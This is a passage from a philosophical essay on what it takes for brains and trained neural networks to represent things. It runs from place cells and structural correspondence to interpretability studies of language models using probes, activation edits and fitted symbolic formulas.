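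Shea looks at survival because he wants content to explain success and failure. We choose whether to ask about the toad's success or about what its cells respond to, but our choice doesn't determine the answer to either question. Similarly, whether we weigh a parcel or measure its volume depends on what we want to know, but its weight doesn't depend on our interests.

Egan's other objection is that we don't need content to explain what the rat does. Once we have said where the place cell normally fires and how its firing affects the rat's path, saying that it *represents* L adds nothing. She thinks this is true even of Shea's "bridging" explanations, which cover many different stimuli and movements, because we can describe the patterns they pick out in terms of the vehicles. Shea had already replied in his book that anyone who accepts all these facts is only objecting to the word "representation",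 but Egan denies that the dispute is verbal.

Shea replies that we can't tell from correlations which outcomes are successes. Suppose we put the rat down somewhere that looks just like L. The same cell fires, and the rat runs into a dead end. It may do this as reliably as it used to reach the food. To explain why the dead end is a failure, we have to mention that the rat learned this behaviour because it led to food.

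Egan's list of what belongs in the theory proper doesn't include this history. She could add it, since it consists of causes like everything else on the list. But then her theory would contain everything that Shea thinks content consists of, including the fact that the behaviour became established because the rat was at L. She could still avoid the word "represents", just as a chemist can describe a puddle of water entirely in terms of H₂O. But avoiding the word wouldn't show that there is no representation, or that its existence depends on what the theorist finds convenient.

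On Shea's theory, a state can have content even when mentioning it explains very little, as with his thermostat. In a reply to other critics, Shea writes that "representations are not posited, they are discovered", and compares them to natural selection. We can explain why most moths in a dark forest are dark by saying that predators catch the pale ones. Natural selection is still happening, even though this explanation doesn't mention it. If this is right, Egan can't refute realism just by giving a good explanation that leaves content out, but a realist also can't establish that a state has content just by giving a good explanation that mentions it. We would need evidence that the state has the correlations and history that Shea's theory requires.

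## What does it take for a system to reason with an internal stand-in?

Shea's rat learned to set off from L in a direction that had led to food. A place cell that fires at L can trigger this response, but it cannot by itself help the rat find a new route from L to somewhere else. To find one, the rat would need something more like a map, with parts that stand for different places and relations between the parts that match the relations between the places.

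The philosopher Chris Swoyer introduced the term *surrogative reasoning* in 1991 for using one object to learn about another. Contessa's *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* illustrates it with a map of the London Underground. Although the map is a piece of glossy paper and the network is made of tunnels, trains and platforms, we can use the map to work out how to get from Holborn to Finsbury Park. The Underground's logo also stands for the network, but we can't use it to work out a journey.

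Surrogative reasoning can lead to a false conclusion even when we read the map correctly. A London Underground map from the 1930s shows no direct line between Euston and Oxford Circus. Someone who reads it correctly today will conclude that no direct train connects them, which is false because the Victoria line now does. Contessa calls this inference valid, because it follows from the standard way of reading the map, but not sound, because its conclusion is false. The old map misrepresents part of today's network but is still right about many other journeys.

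On Contessa's account, a map represents a network only for someone who interprets it. That is plausible for paper maps, but there is no one inside a rat's brain to interpret a map. If the brain contains a stand-in for the rat's surroundings, ordinary causal processes have to fill the interpreter's role.

### A map with four places

Suppose a driverless trolley carries parcels from a dock along a track that stops at a mill, then a church, then an inn. It has four memory cells labelled "dock", "mill", "church" and "inn", linked in that order. When someone loads a parcel for the church, the trolley finds the "church" cell, counts the links between it and the "dock" cell, and drives that many stops. It counts two links, so it drives two stops and arrives at the church.

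This works because there is a *structural correspondence* between the cells and the stops. Let f be the mapping from cells to stops that the labels give, so that f(1) is the dock, f(2) is the mill, and so on. Let L(a, b) mean that a link joins cells a and b, and let N(x, y) mean that x and y are neighbouring stops. The mapping is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of cells a and b,

L(a, b) if and only if N(f(a), f(b))

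Now suppose a technician swaps the labels on cells 2 and 3.

| Cells | Link? | Stops with the correct labels | Neighbours? | Stops with the swapped labels | Neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | yes | dock, mill | yes | dock, church | no |
| 2 and 3 | yes | mill, church | yes | church, mill | yes |
| 3 and 4 | yes | church, inn | yes | mill, inn | no |
| 1 and 3 | no | dock, church | no | dock, mill | yes |
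| 2 and 4 | no | mill, inn | no | church, inn | yes |
| 1 and 4 | no | dock, inn | no | dock, inn | no |

The correspondence now fails for four of the six pairs, and we can predict exactly what will go wrong. A parcel for the church will travel one stop, to the mill, and a parcel for the mill will travel two stops, to the church. Parcels for the inn will still arrive.

If the technician reversed all four labels instead, so that cell 1 was "inn" and cell 4 was "dock", every parcel would arrive, because the links would again match the track. So the pattern of links doesn't determine which cell stands for which stop. That depends on the labels or, in a brain, on something like where each cell normally fires.

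### Why correspondence alone is cheap

In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, but nothing else about it. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing. To explain what it means for two things to have the same structure, he imagined a map with a dot for each person and a line between two dots if those people know each other. A line on paper is nothing like knowing someone, but the dots and the people have the same structure. Newman's objection was that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are enough of them and we may choose the relation.

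For example, we can pair a spoon, a coin, a button and a key with the dock, the mill, the church and the inn, in that order. We can then define a relation that holds only between the spoon and the coin, the coin and the button, and the button and the key. Two objects are related exactly when their stops are neighbours. Four objects form six pairs, and a relation like this either holds or doesn't for each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such relations. However we pair the objects with the stops, exactly one of the 64 will match the track.

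If structural correspondence were enough for representation, the contents of a kitchen drawer would represent the trolley's track and countless other things. The same problem arises for neurons and neural network activations. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against inferring that a language model represents colours, places or dates just because its activations correspond to them in structure. The correspondence might be a coincidence, or a side effect of another correspondence that explains the model's behaviour more directly.

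### Putting the correspondence to use

The usual remedy is to require *exploitation*, which means that the system uses the correspondence in a way that explains how it performs some task. Williams quotes three conditions from Lee and Calder (2023):

1. The system undertakes a task, such as getting to a certain place.
2. The outcome depends on a mechanism with a component that resembles, in its structure, the items that matter to the task.
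3. Success depends on how closely the component resembles those items.

The trolley meets all three conditions. The objects in the drawer don't, because nothing responds to the relation we invented for them.

In his reply to the psychologist Randy Gallistel, Shea adds that a relation between inner states can be part of a map only if the system uses that relation in its processing. On Gallistel's account, the brain computes with the relations between its representations of places, but not with those between its representations of colours.

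The honeybee's dance is a useful test of this restriction. The dances can be ordered in the same way as the distances they signal, so they look rather like a map. But the other bees respond to one dance at a time, and nothing they do depends on how two dances are related. Shea (2023), in *Organized representations forming a computationally useful processing structure*, calls the dances "organized" because similar dances stand for similar distances, but he denies that they represent in the way a map does.

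### How a rat might plan a route

A rat's place cells are in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. If these cells only correlated with places, they would be like the trolley's labels without its links. But cells for neighbouring places also tend to excite one another. When the rat rests, the cells sometimes fire in sequences that match routes through its surroundings. Neuroscientists call this activity "offline" because the rat's current location isn't driving it.

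Several models of navigation use these sequences to explain how a rat could plan a route. In the simplified version Shea describes, activity passes along different chains of cells from the rat's starting point to its goal, and the rat takes the route that matches the shortest chain. Suppose each cell takes 10 milliseconds to excite the next. If one chain to the food has four links, it will take 40 milliseconds, while a chain with seven will take 70, so the rat will choose the first route. It could do this even if it had never run that route from end to end. On Shea's account, each cell's firing represents a place, and when one cell activates another, this represents that their places are near each other.

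These models predict particular mistakes. If we put a glass wall between two neighbouring places, the cells for those places will still excite each other until the rat learns about the wall, so the rat should plan routes through it. The models also predict that if we strengthened the connection between the cells for two distant places, the rat should start to plan as if those places were close together. Results like these would be better evidence than recordings of the sequences, because a rat's brain could produce sequences that match routes without using them to choose one. Shea says only that the rat's cognitive map is "plausibly" a structural representation.

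### Does a better map cause more success?

Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argue in *Structural representations* (2017) that structural similarity is the "fuel of success", meaning that how closely an inner map resembles its target can be causally relevant to how well the system does. They use an *interventionist* account of causation, on which one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first, while holding other influences fixed, would change the second.

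When the technician swaps two labels on the trolley's map, the map resembles the track less closely, and parcels for two of the three stops go astray. Suppose the town then moves the church to the first stop and the mill to the second. The swapped labels become correct, and every parcel arrives. We can therefore restore success by changing either the map or the town, which suggests that success depends on the relation between them.

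But moving the buildings changes nothing inside the trolley, which still drives the same number of stops for each label. The resemblance helps explain why the trolley succeeds, but the labels and links are enough to explain how it moves. This role for the resemblance is more modest than the word "fuel" suggests, but it fits Shea's view of what content is for.

Gładziejewski also responds to Ramsey's job description challenge, proposing that a mechanism is representational if part of it resembles a target in structure, guides action, and can work when decoupled from the target, and if the system can detect its own errors. Facchin objects that some receptors meet even these conditions. If receptors are only causal links, as Ramsey believes, then a mechanism can meet the conditions without being representational.

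In some thermostats, a metal strip bends further as the room warms, so its positions come in the same order as the temperatures. The thermostat wouldn't work without this match, so the strip seems to meet Lee and Calder's three conditions. Shea could answer this objection by saying that the strip is like the bee's dance, because nothing in the thermostat responds to a relation between two positions of the strip. Facchin could reply that a chain of place cells is also just a series of causes.

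That is true, but everything in a brain is a series of causes, and even a paper map works by reflecting light into someone's eyes. A more useful question, as with Watt's governor, is whether a list of the causes would miss anything. A map passes this test better than a collection of receptors. On a tram line with 50 stops, 49 links give the distance between any of 1,225 pairs of stops. If the middle link is missing, all 625 pairs on opposite sides of the gap are affected. A system that had learned each journey separately could lose one and keep the others. Errors that occur together in this way would be good evidence that a system relies on a single map.

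### Can a deflationist accept all this?

Egan could accept every causal claim in this account. We use the mapping f to draw a conclusion about the stops from a fact about the links. Facts about the cells, the labels and the track explain why the conclusion is usually true and why the parcel arrives. On her view, saying that cell 3 *represents* the church is a convenient way to summarise the mapping and the causal facts.

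She can still make the same predictions, since the mapping and the causal facts predict the trolley's mistakes as well as its successes. But those facts also leave less room for our interests than in the case of the frog. Only two of the 24 ways to pair four cells with four stops preserve the structure. When the trolley is working properly, a request for the church leads it to cell 3, which rules out the reversed pairing and leaves one that doesn't depend on what we want to explain.

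After the technician swaps the labels, the deflationist has a better case. Cell 2's label now pairs it with the church, but its position in the chain still pairs it with the mill. We could say the map is wrong, or that the map is fine and the trolley is looking up the wrong cell. Both descriptions predict the same deliveries. Shea could say that cell 2 still represents the mill because deliveries used to succeed when the trolley used it that way. But if the trolley had left the factory with its labels swapped, it would have no such history, and I can't see what else would settle the question.

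A similar question arises about what the connections between place cells represent. They might represent that two places are close, that the trip between them is quick, or that the rat usually visits one after the other. These normally go together, but experimenters can separate them, for instance by covering a short path with deep sand so that it takes longer than a detour. If the rat's planning then followed time and not distance, we would have a reason to think the connections represent travel time rather than closeness, and that reason wouldn't depend on our convenience.

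Some philosophers accept mental representations but deny that representation depends on truth. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, starts from idealised scientific models, which support useful inferences despite being false. He says the same of *mental models*, the flexible bodies of knowledge that people use to reason about a situation. On his account, a model represents something if it lets its user draw conclusions about that thing, and we should judge it by whether it is adequate for a purpose. Brains can't stipulate what their models represent, as scientists can, so Pesonen appeals to learning, which selects models that support inferences about the task at hand.

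This is a good description of how people use simplified models, but it makes accuracy and usefulness hard to separate. A map with one station in the wrong place is adequate for anyone who isn't going there, but to explain why it fails a traveller who is, we have to say that the map is inaccurate. An accurate map can also be useless because its print is too small to read. A model is often adequate for a purpose because it matches its target in the ways that matter for that purpose. Without an explanation of this kind, calling a model adequate only restates that it works.

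### A language model that tracks the length of a line

Language models sometimes have to continue text broken into lines of a fixed width, as in old emails. People can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, without their character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, predicts the line breaks.

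Researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, a language model usually predicted the line breaks correctly. In their main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so the model starts a new line.

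Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions of activation space capture 95 per cent of the variation among them. The team also found ten features that respond to different, overlapping stretches of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters, and compared them with place cells on a straight track. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, found features with similar hill-shaped responses. It also found that automatically generated labels often missed the features' role in counting.

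The same states can therefore be described as ten features or as one curve. Mace and Roskies might see this as another case where nothing determines what the vehicles are. But Gurnee and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent accounts of the same computation, and Egan's realism about vehicles requires no more than that.

The curve makes it possible to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. The comparison takes place in *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A simplified version, with all the counts on a circle, shows how it works. Suppose each character takes up 2 degrees, so a count of 45 is at 90 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. The head turns the count forward by 10 degrees and then takes the dot product of the two points. On a circle of radius 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them:

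match = cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

If the width is 50 and the count is 45, the match is cos 0° = 1. If the count is only 20, it is cos 50°, or about 0.64. If the width is 80 and the count is 75, the match is 1 again, so the same rotation detects the end of a line of any width. The real curve is more complicated, and the model uses several heads with different rotations. One head alone couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

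To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain it from the activations in an early layer. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. They then changed the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for a different count, c:

new activation = old activation − μ(42) + μ(c)

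Changing the activations within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Changing a later state that tracks how many characters remain was similarly successful.

They also found a way to cause mistakes by editing the text instead of the activations. In records of changes to computer code, @@ can mark a sensible place to restart the count. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to @@. Inserting @@ into the "aluminum" text, without changing the length of the line, drew the attention of these heads and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code, and pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to be more disruptive.

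The illusion also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, and its answers depended on how much text came after the @@. We would expect this if the model had started counting in the wrong place, but not if the symbols had just made the text look like code, where lines break for other reasons.

Williams's warning about side effects also applies here, because lines with more characters usually have more tokens. The heads start with an estimate of about four characters per token, but they then adjust it according to whether the tokens are longer or shorter than average, so the state tracks characters better than a token count would. Probes that read the character count from the activations after an early layer were still typically off by about five characters.

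It is harder to show that the model uses the *geometry* of the curve. Swapping one count for another shows that the model uses the count's position on the curve, but the swap could work just as well if the model had 150 unrelated codes and a table of what to do with each. The attention heads provide better evidence. A single rotation can treat 45 out of 50 and 75 out of 80 alike only because the counts are arranged regularly.

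I think this is enough to say that the model exploits the arrangement, though not as a rat might exploit a map. The model uses the curve to do something like subtraction, rather than moving along it from one count to the next to plan ahead. This is closer to Shea's example of a neuron that adds the firing rates of two others. He counts those firing rates as organised, but not as a map. Researchers could test the role of the geometry more directly by turning the count curve a little further before the comparison. If the model relies on the arrangement, it should then break lines too early, by about the same number of characters at every line width.

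## What evidence shows that a trained network uses a representation?

Researchers can decode the length of a line from Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, but the better evidence that the model uses this length is that editing its representation changes the line breaks. Philosophers have tried to state in general terms what such evidence must include.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that activations in a language model represent a property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

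Yetman gives four conditions that together are enough for a state to represent something:

1. Information: the state carries information about the thing.
2. Exploitability: the system is able to use that information.
3. Behaviour: using it enables the system to behave robustly towards the thing, despite small changes in circumstances.
4. Role: the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

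Robust behaviour is close to unification in the explanatory standard, and researchers can test use, exploitability and role by intervening. But Yetman leaves out misrepresentation. An accurate map can mislead a driver who holds it the wrong way round, and a map that is right only about the motorways is enough for a driver who never leaves them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets conditions specifically for beliefs, also treats the misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes.

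Yetman's examples show that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. But we still have to mention the map's mistakes to explain why the driver gets lost when she turns off the motorway, just as with the map that had one station in the wrong place.

A rifle's firing pin also seems to meet Yetman's conditions, since it carries information about the trigger and reliably helps to fire the gun. So we still have to ask whether a simpler explanation works as well.

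### Measuring information

Yetman defines information as *mutual information*, which measures how much our uncertainty about one thing falls when we learn another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) *bits*. The *entropy* of X, written H(X), is the average surprise of learning its value, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains if we already know Y.

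Suppose the food in our simulated rat's maze is equally often on the left and on the right, and a state in the network agrees with its side 90 per cent of the time, whichever side that is. Then:

H(X) = 1 bit

H(X | Y) = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

I(X, Y) ≈ 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

A state that is right 90 per cent of the time carries only about half of the available information. One that is right 60 per cent of the time would carry only 0.03 bits, but that would still meet Yetman's information condition, which requires only an amount above zero.

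A state that agreed with the food's side only 10 per cent of the time would also carry 0.53 bits, because we could reverse it. The food carries exactly as much information about the state as the state does about the food. So we can't tell from mutual information which of the two represents the other, or when the state is mistaken.

Researchers estimate the information in a network's activations by training a probe on them. If the probe's error is low, the activations carry the information in a form the probe can read. But a complicated probe may compute the answer itself, so researchers prefer small, simple ones. Even a simple probe can sometimes get the answer indirectly. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for traces of the options that a language model had not chosen, and found that a probe could identify such an option by elimination if it could tell which one the model had chosen.

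A probe can also detect the wrong property. Yetman describes an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The probes were right between 72 and 97 per cent of the time. When the researchers added "not" to the statements, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes to below chance. The probes had apparently learned to detect a property that correlated with truth in the original statements but was not truth itself.

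### Could the network be looking up the answers?

A network might need no representations if it had memorised what to do with each input. But such a *look-up table* is useless for inputs that aren't in it, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12. Yetman therefore argues that when networks succeed on inputs they can't have seen before, we should reject the look-up table explanation and prefer one in terms of representations.

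One of Yetman's examples is a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the colour range, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. They then shifted the pairings so that every code had a new name but the colours kept the same relations to one another. The model was just as successful, at 36 per cent, although these pairings were unlikely to have appeared in its training data. With random pairings, its success rate was only 13 per cent.

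A defender of look-up tables can suggest a looser table that groups similar inputs. A translation program with such a table could translate "kitty" as *chaton* without having seen the word before, because "kitty" shares more pairs of letters with "kitten" than with "cat". Yetman replies that the program has representations, since it compares new words with stored features. Perhaps it does, but they represent pairs of letters, not kittens. Success with new inputs is good evidence against a simple table, but it doesn't show what the network represents.

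Yetman agrees that behaviour can't show whether a system uses a representation. A driver who finds her children's school from an unfamiliar starting point might have a map in her head, or she might have tried every road. We have to examine her internal processes to find out which.

### A network that adds angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this for a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

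The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement *grokking*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

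The method the network learned works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Adding these angles gives 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, the time five hours after 9 o'clock.

The network stores each number as a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle. It finds the point for the sum using two trigonometric identities:

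cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 5 on the clock, the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which is highest when c is correct:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

With k = 1, the numbers go round the circle once, and neighbouring answers get nearly the same score. The right answer scores 1, and an answer one too high scores 0.998. The network separates them more clearly by adding the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5, and an answer one too high would score about −2.

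When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy dropped to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than with nothing removed. A formula containing only waves of these five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

The explanation covers thousands of sums with one rule, and a look-up table could not have produced the right answers for pairs the network never saw. Removing the frequencies shows that the network needs them, but changing the number they represent would be a stricter test. If we moved one number forward one step on all five circles, the answer should be one too high.

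This is the best case for the deflationary account. The function and the algorithm explain nearly everything the network does, and the ecological component of Egan's theory adds almost nothing. If the network gets a sum wrong, we can explain the error without mentioning anything outside mathematics.

Even the numbers that a mechanism's states stand for depend on our labels. If we multiply every number on a 12-hour clock by 5 and keep the remainder after dividing by 12, 9 stays at 9, 5 becomes 1 and 2 becomes 10. The sum 9 + 5 = 2 becomes 9 + 1 = 10, which is also correct. A mechanism that adds under one labelling also adds under the other, so we can't tell from its internal workings which numbers its states stand for. We know only because the researchers chose the labels on the inputs and outputs. This resembles the gate that computes either AND or OR, and it fits Egan's more recent claim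 that mathematical content is partly pragmatic too.

In related networks, what researchers find depends heavily on the mathematical description they choose. Transformers can also learn to multiply in this remainder arithmetic, but researchers who looked for a few clear frequencies found nearly all of them mixed together. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. When the divisor is prime, every number except 0 is a power of one particular number, so we can multiply by adding exponents. With 7 as the divisor, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6. The product of 2 and 6 is 12, which leaves 5, and so does 3⁵. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the frequencies become few and clear, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

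So researchers may fail to find a simple structure because they are using the wrong description. The same discovery makes it less clear what kind of device the network is, because an adder and a multiplier can combine angles by the same mechanism and differ only in which angle is assigned to each number.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned the task from pictures instead of symbols for numbers.

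However, two networks that give the same answers may compute them differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues named the method in Nanda's network the "clock" and found that other networks learn a different one, the "pizza". Some networks run more than one method in parallel. Nanda's network also changed methods during training. Early on, it answered the training pairs correctly because it had memorised them. The circles developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped when further training removed those answers.

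### A network that keeps track of a board

Othello is played on a board of 64 squares with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Players take turns placing a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, then turn the trapped discs over. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc, so we need to know who holds which squares to tell which moves are legal.

In a 2023 experiment that Yetman also discusses, Li and colleagues trained a transformer to continue transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts listed only the moves and did not mention the rules or the board. At its best, the network chose a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time. They then trained it again without a quarter of the possible games, and it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time on ordinary games, many of which it could not have memorised.

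Li and colleagues also trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Only the more complicated, nonlinear probes succeeded, and probes that flexible could work out the board from activations that merely pass on the list of moves. The natural baseline for their error is therefore the error of the same probes on an untrained copy of the network.

Later that year, Neel Nanda and two colleagues found that a simple linear probe works if it classifies discs as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours". To see why, suppose a unit is at 1 when the disc on a certain square is mine and at −1 when it is yours. A cutoff at 0 then separates mine from yours. But a black disc puts the unit at 1 on black's turns and at −1 on white's, so no cutoff separates black from white. Because a linear probe can compute so little itself, its success is better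 evidence that the board state is available to the rest of the network.

The change of labels also matters for what we say the network represents. If we know whose turn it is, "black" and "mine" give the same information, so we can't choose between them based on the probe's success. But we have a reason to prefer "mine" that doesn't depend on our convenience. The rules for legal moves are the same for both players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", so a network that used these categories could apply one set of rules on every turn.

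To test whether the network uses its encoding of the board, the same researchers edited the activations in each layer to change a disc from "yours" to "mine". The network then predicted moves that fitted the edited board, so the claim that it represents the board has the required support from an intervention.

The edited state also misrepresents the game, since it marks an opponent's disc as the current player's, and the network then uses it, but the researchers introduced that mistake. Evidence from the rare games in which the unedited network chooses an illegal move would be more convincing, if the probe found a mistaken board on which that move would have been legal.

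The researchers also found an important exception. Late in a game, the network often computes its next move before it computes the board, although the board can still be read from the network. This is probably because nearly every empty square is a legal move by then, so it is enough to know which squares are empty. At that stage, this simpler explanation seems to be right, rather than the claim that the network uses the board to compute its move.

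### Readable but not used

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), which uses the Othello network as a case study, points out that if representing something just means carrying information about it, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. A good probe would then be nearly all the evidence we need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers spent much of 2016 to 2019 using probes to catalogue the information in networks. More recent experiments show how much such a catalogue can leave open.

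Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied how language models write rhyming couplets. If the first line ends with "fright", for example, the second might end with "night". They wanted to know whether a model already has the rhyme ready at the line break, before it starts the second line. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe predicted the couplet's last word much better from the activations at the line break than from those at the words that followed.

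They then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, this switched the couplet to the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time in Google's Gemma-3-27B. It almost never did so in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which switched only when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. So all three models had readable information about the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma used it there.

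A network may still use a representation even if editing it does nothing, because the network may have a backup. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down when lightning strikes it during a kitchen fire. Preventing only one of the two would not have saved the house. But a backup doesn't explain the results for Qwen and Llama. If the line break had held a working copy of the rhyme, replacing the activations at the rhyming word should have made little difference, at least in the later layers, but it was highly effective in every layer.

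The main figures come from only five pairs of poems, with 20 attempts for each, and the true rate for Gemma could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78 per cent. The contrast with the other two models is much too large for this uncertainty to matter. Ma and Rui also traced Gemma's use of the line break to five attention heads that carry information to it from the rhyming word. Replacing the information these heads carried along that route changed the rhyme 57 per cent of the time, about nine-tenths of the full effect.

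In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for facts about category membership, such as that Paris is part of France. They first tested whether they could read the right category off a model's activations. Then they edited the activations, for example by subtracting the direction for "part of France" and adding the one for "part of Germany". They counted an edit as successful if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

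| Model | Subject | Category read correctly | Edit succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | organisations | 96% | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | research topics | 69% | 14% |
| Qwen3 14B | people | 85% | 25% |
| Qwen3 14B | organisms | 80% | 12% |

The edits worked reasonably often in most cases, and the exceptions were mainly research topics and Qwen3 14B. Their success also depended on the direction of the edit. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded 56 per cent of the time on average, while random edits of the same size succeeded about once in 700 attempts. So models do sometimes use what we can read in them. But for organisms, the first column of results alone would have made Qwen3 14B look like a better case than it was.

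In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared what a probe could decode from a model with what the model output over the course of training. The experiment tested six sizes of the language model Pythia, each at eight stages of training, on four kinds of task. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, a probe could identify the right answer almost perfectly at every size. The models' own outputs took much longer to catch up. In the largest model, they started out barely better than guessing and became good only at the end of training.

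Xun then pushed the activations along the direction that the probe used. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, this affected the answers no more than a random push did. In four it made the answers worse, and in one it improved them. Xun had preregistered two hypotheses about how the effects would change with size and with training, and the results for both were indeterminate.

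The models may still use the property. Suppose one unit in our simulated rat's network tracks the food and controls the rat's turns, while a second unit copies the first but affects nothing. A probe could read the food's side from the copy, and changing the copy would have no effect, even though the network uses this information. Xun tested only one simple kind of edit, which depends on the best direction for reading the property also being good for changing it. The results show that this is unsafe to assume. A property that is readable so early may also be obvious from the words of the question, in which case the probe is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

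### Replacing the encodings with a formula

Researchers can try to replace everything a network has encoded about its input, instead of editing one property. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, using a formula that treats the input as an arrangement of symbols.

The formula has to keep track of order, because 4 − 7 is different from 7 − 4. If we gave each number its own vector and simply added the vectors, both would have the same total. So the formula pairs each item, or *filler*, with its position, or *role*:

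encoding = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a vector for a filler and each r is a vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network's activations. In the simplest case, the filler for a number is the number itself, the role "first" is (1, 0) and the role "second" is (0, 1). Then 4 − 7 becomes 4 × (1, 0) + 7 × (0, 1) = (4, 7), and 7 − 4 becomes (7, 4).

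McCoy and colleagues fitted such formulas to GPT-OSS, an openly available language model from OpenAI, as it did six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They then replaced the model's encodings of the input in every layer with the formulas' output and let the rest of the model produce the answer. The model did almost as well as with its own encodings, and the largest drop in accuracy was 2.36 per cent, in arithmetic.

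These formulas can easily fail, so Newman's objection that we can find almost any structure in anything if we may choose the relations freely doesn't seem to apply here. In smaller networks that copied or rearranged lists of letters, McCoy and colleagues tried several schemes for assigning roles to the letters. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbors, fitted worse than one with 21 roles, based on the distance from each end of the list. A formula that ignored order also did badly, except in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, for which the original order doesn't matter.

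The researchers could also change only one part of an encoding. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS should answer −14. If they subtracted the part of the formula for the 3 and added the corresponding part for an 8, it should answer −34. Such edits worked about 98 per cent of the time. When they edited the role of "polite" in a sentence about polite tourists, the model treated the economists in the sentence as the polite ones. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90 per cent.

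This is strong evidence that the model uses these encodings, because the formula predicts how the model's answers will change. But the formula describes only how the model encodes the input, not how it produces the encodings or does the sum. The formula may also contain distinctions that the model doesn't make. The researchers chose the roles themselves, so this is another case of scientists assigning provisional contents to find the vehicles, as Mace and Roskies would expect.

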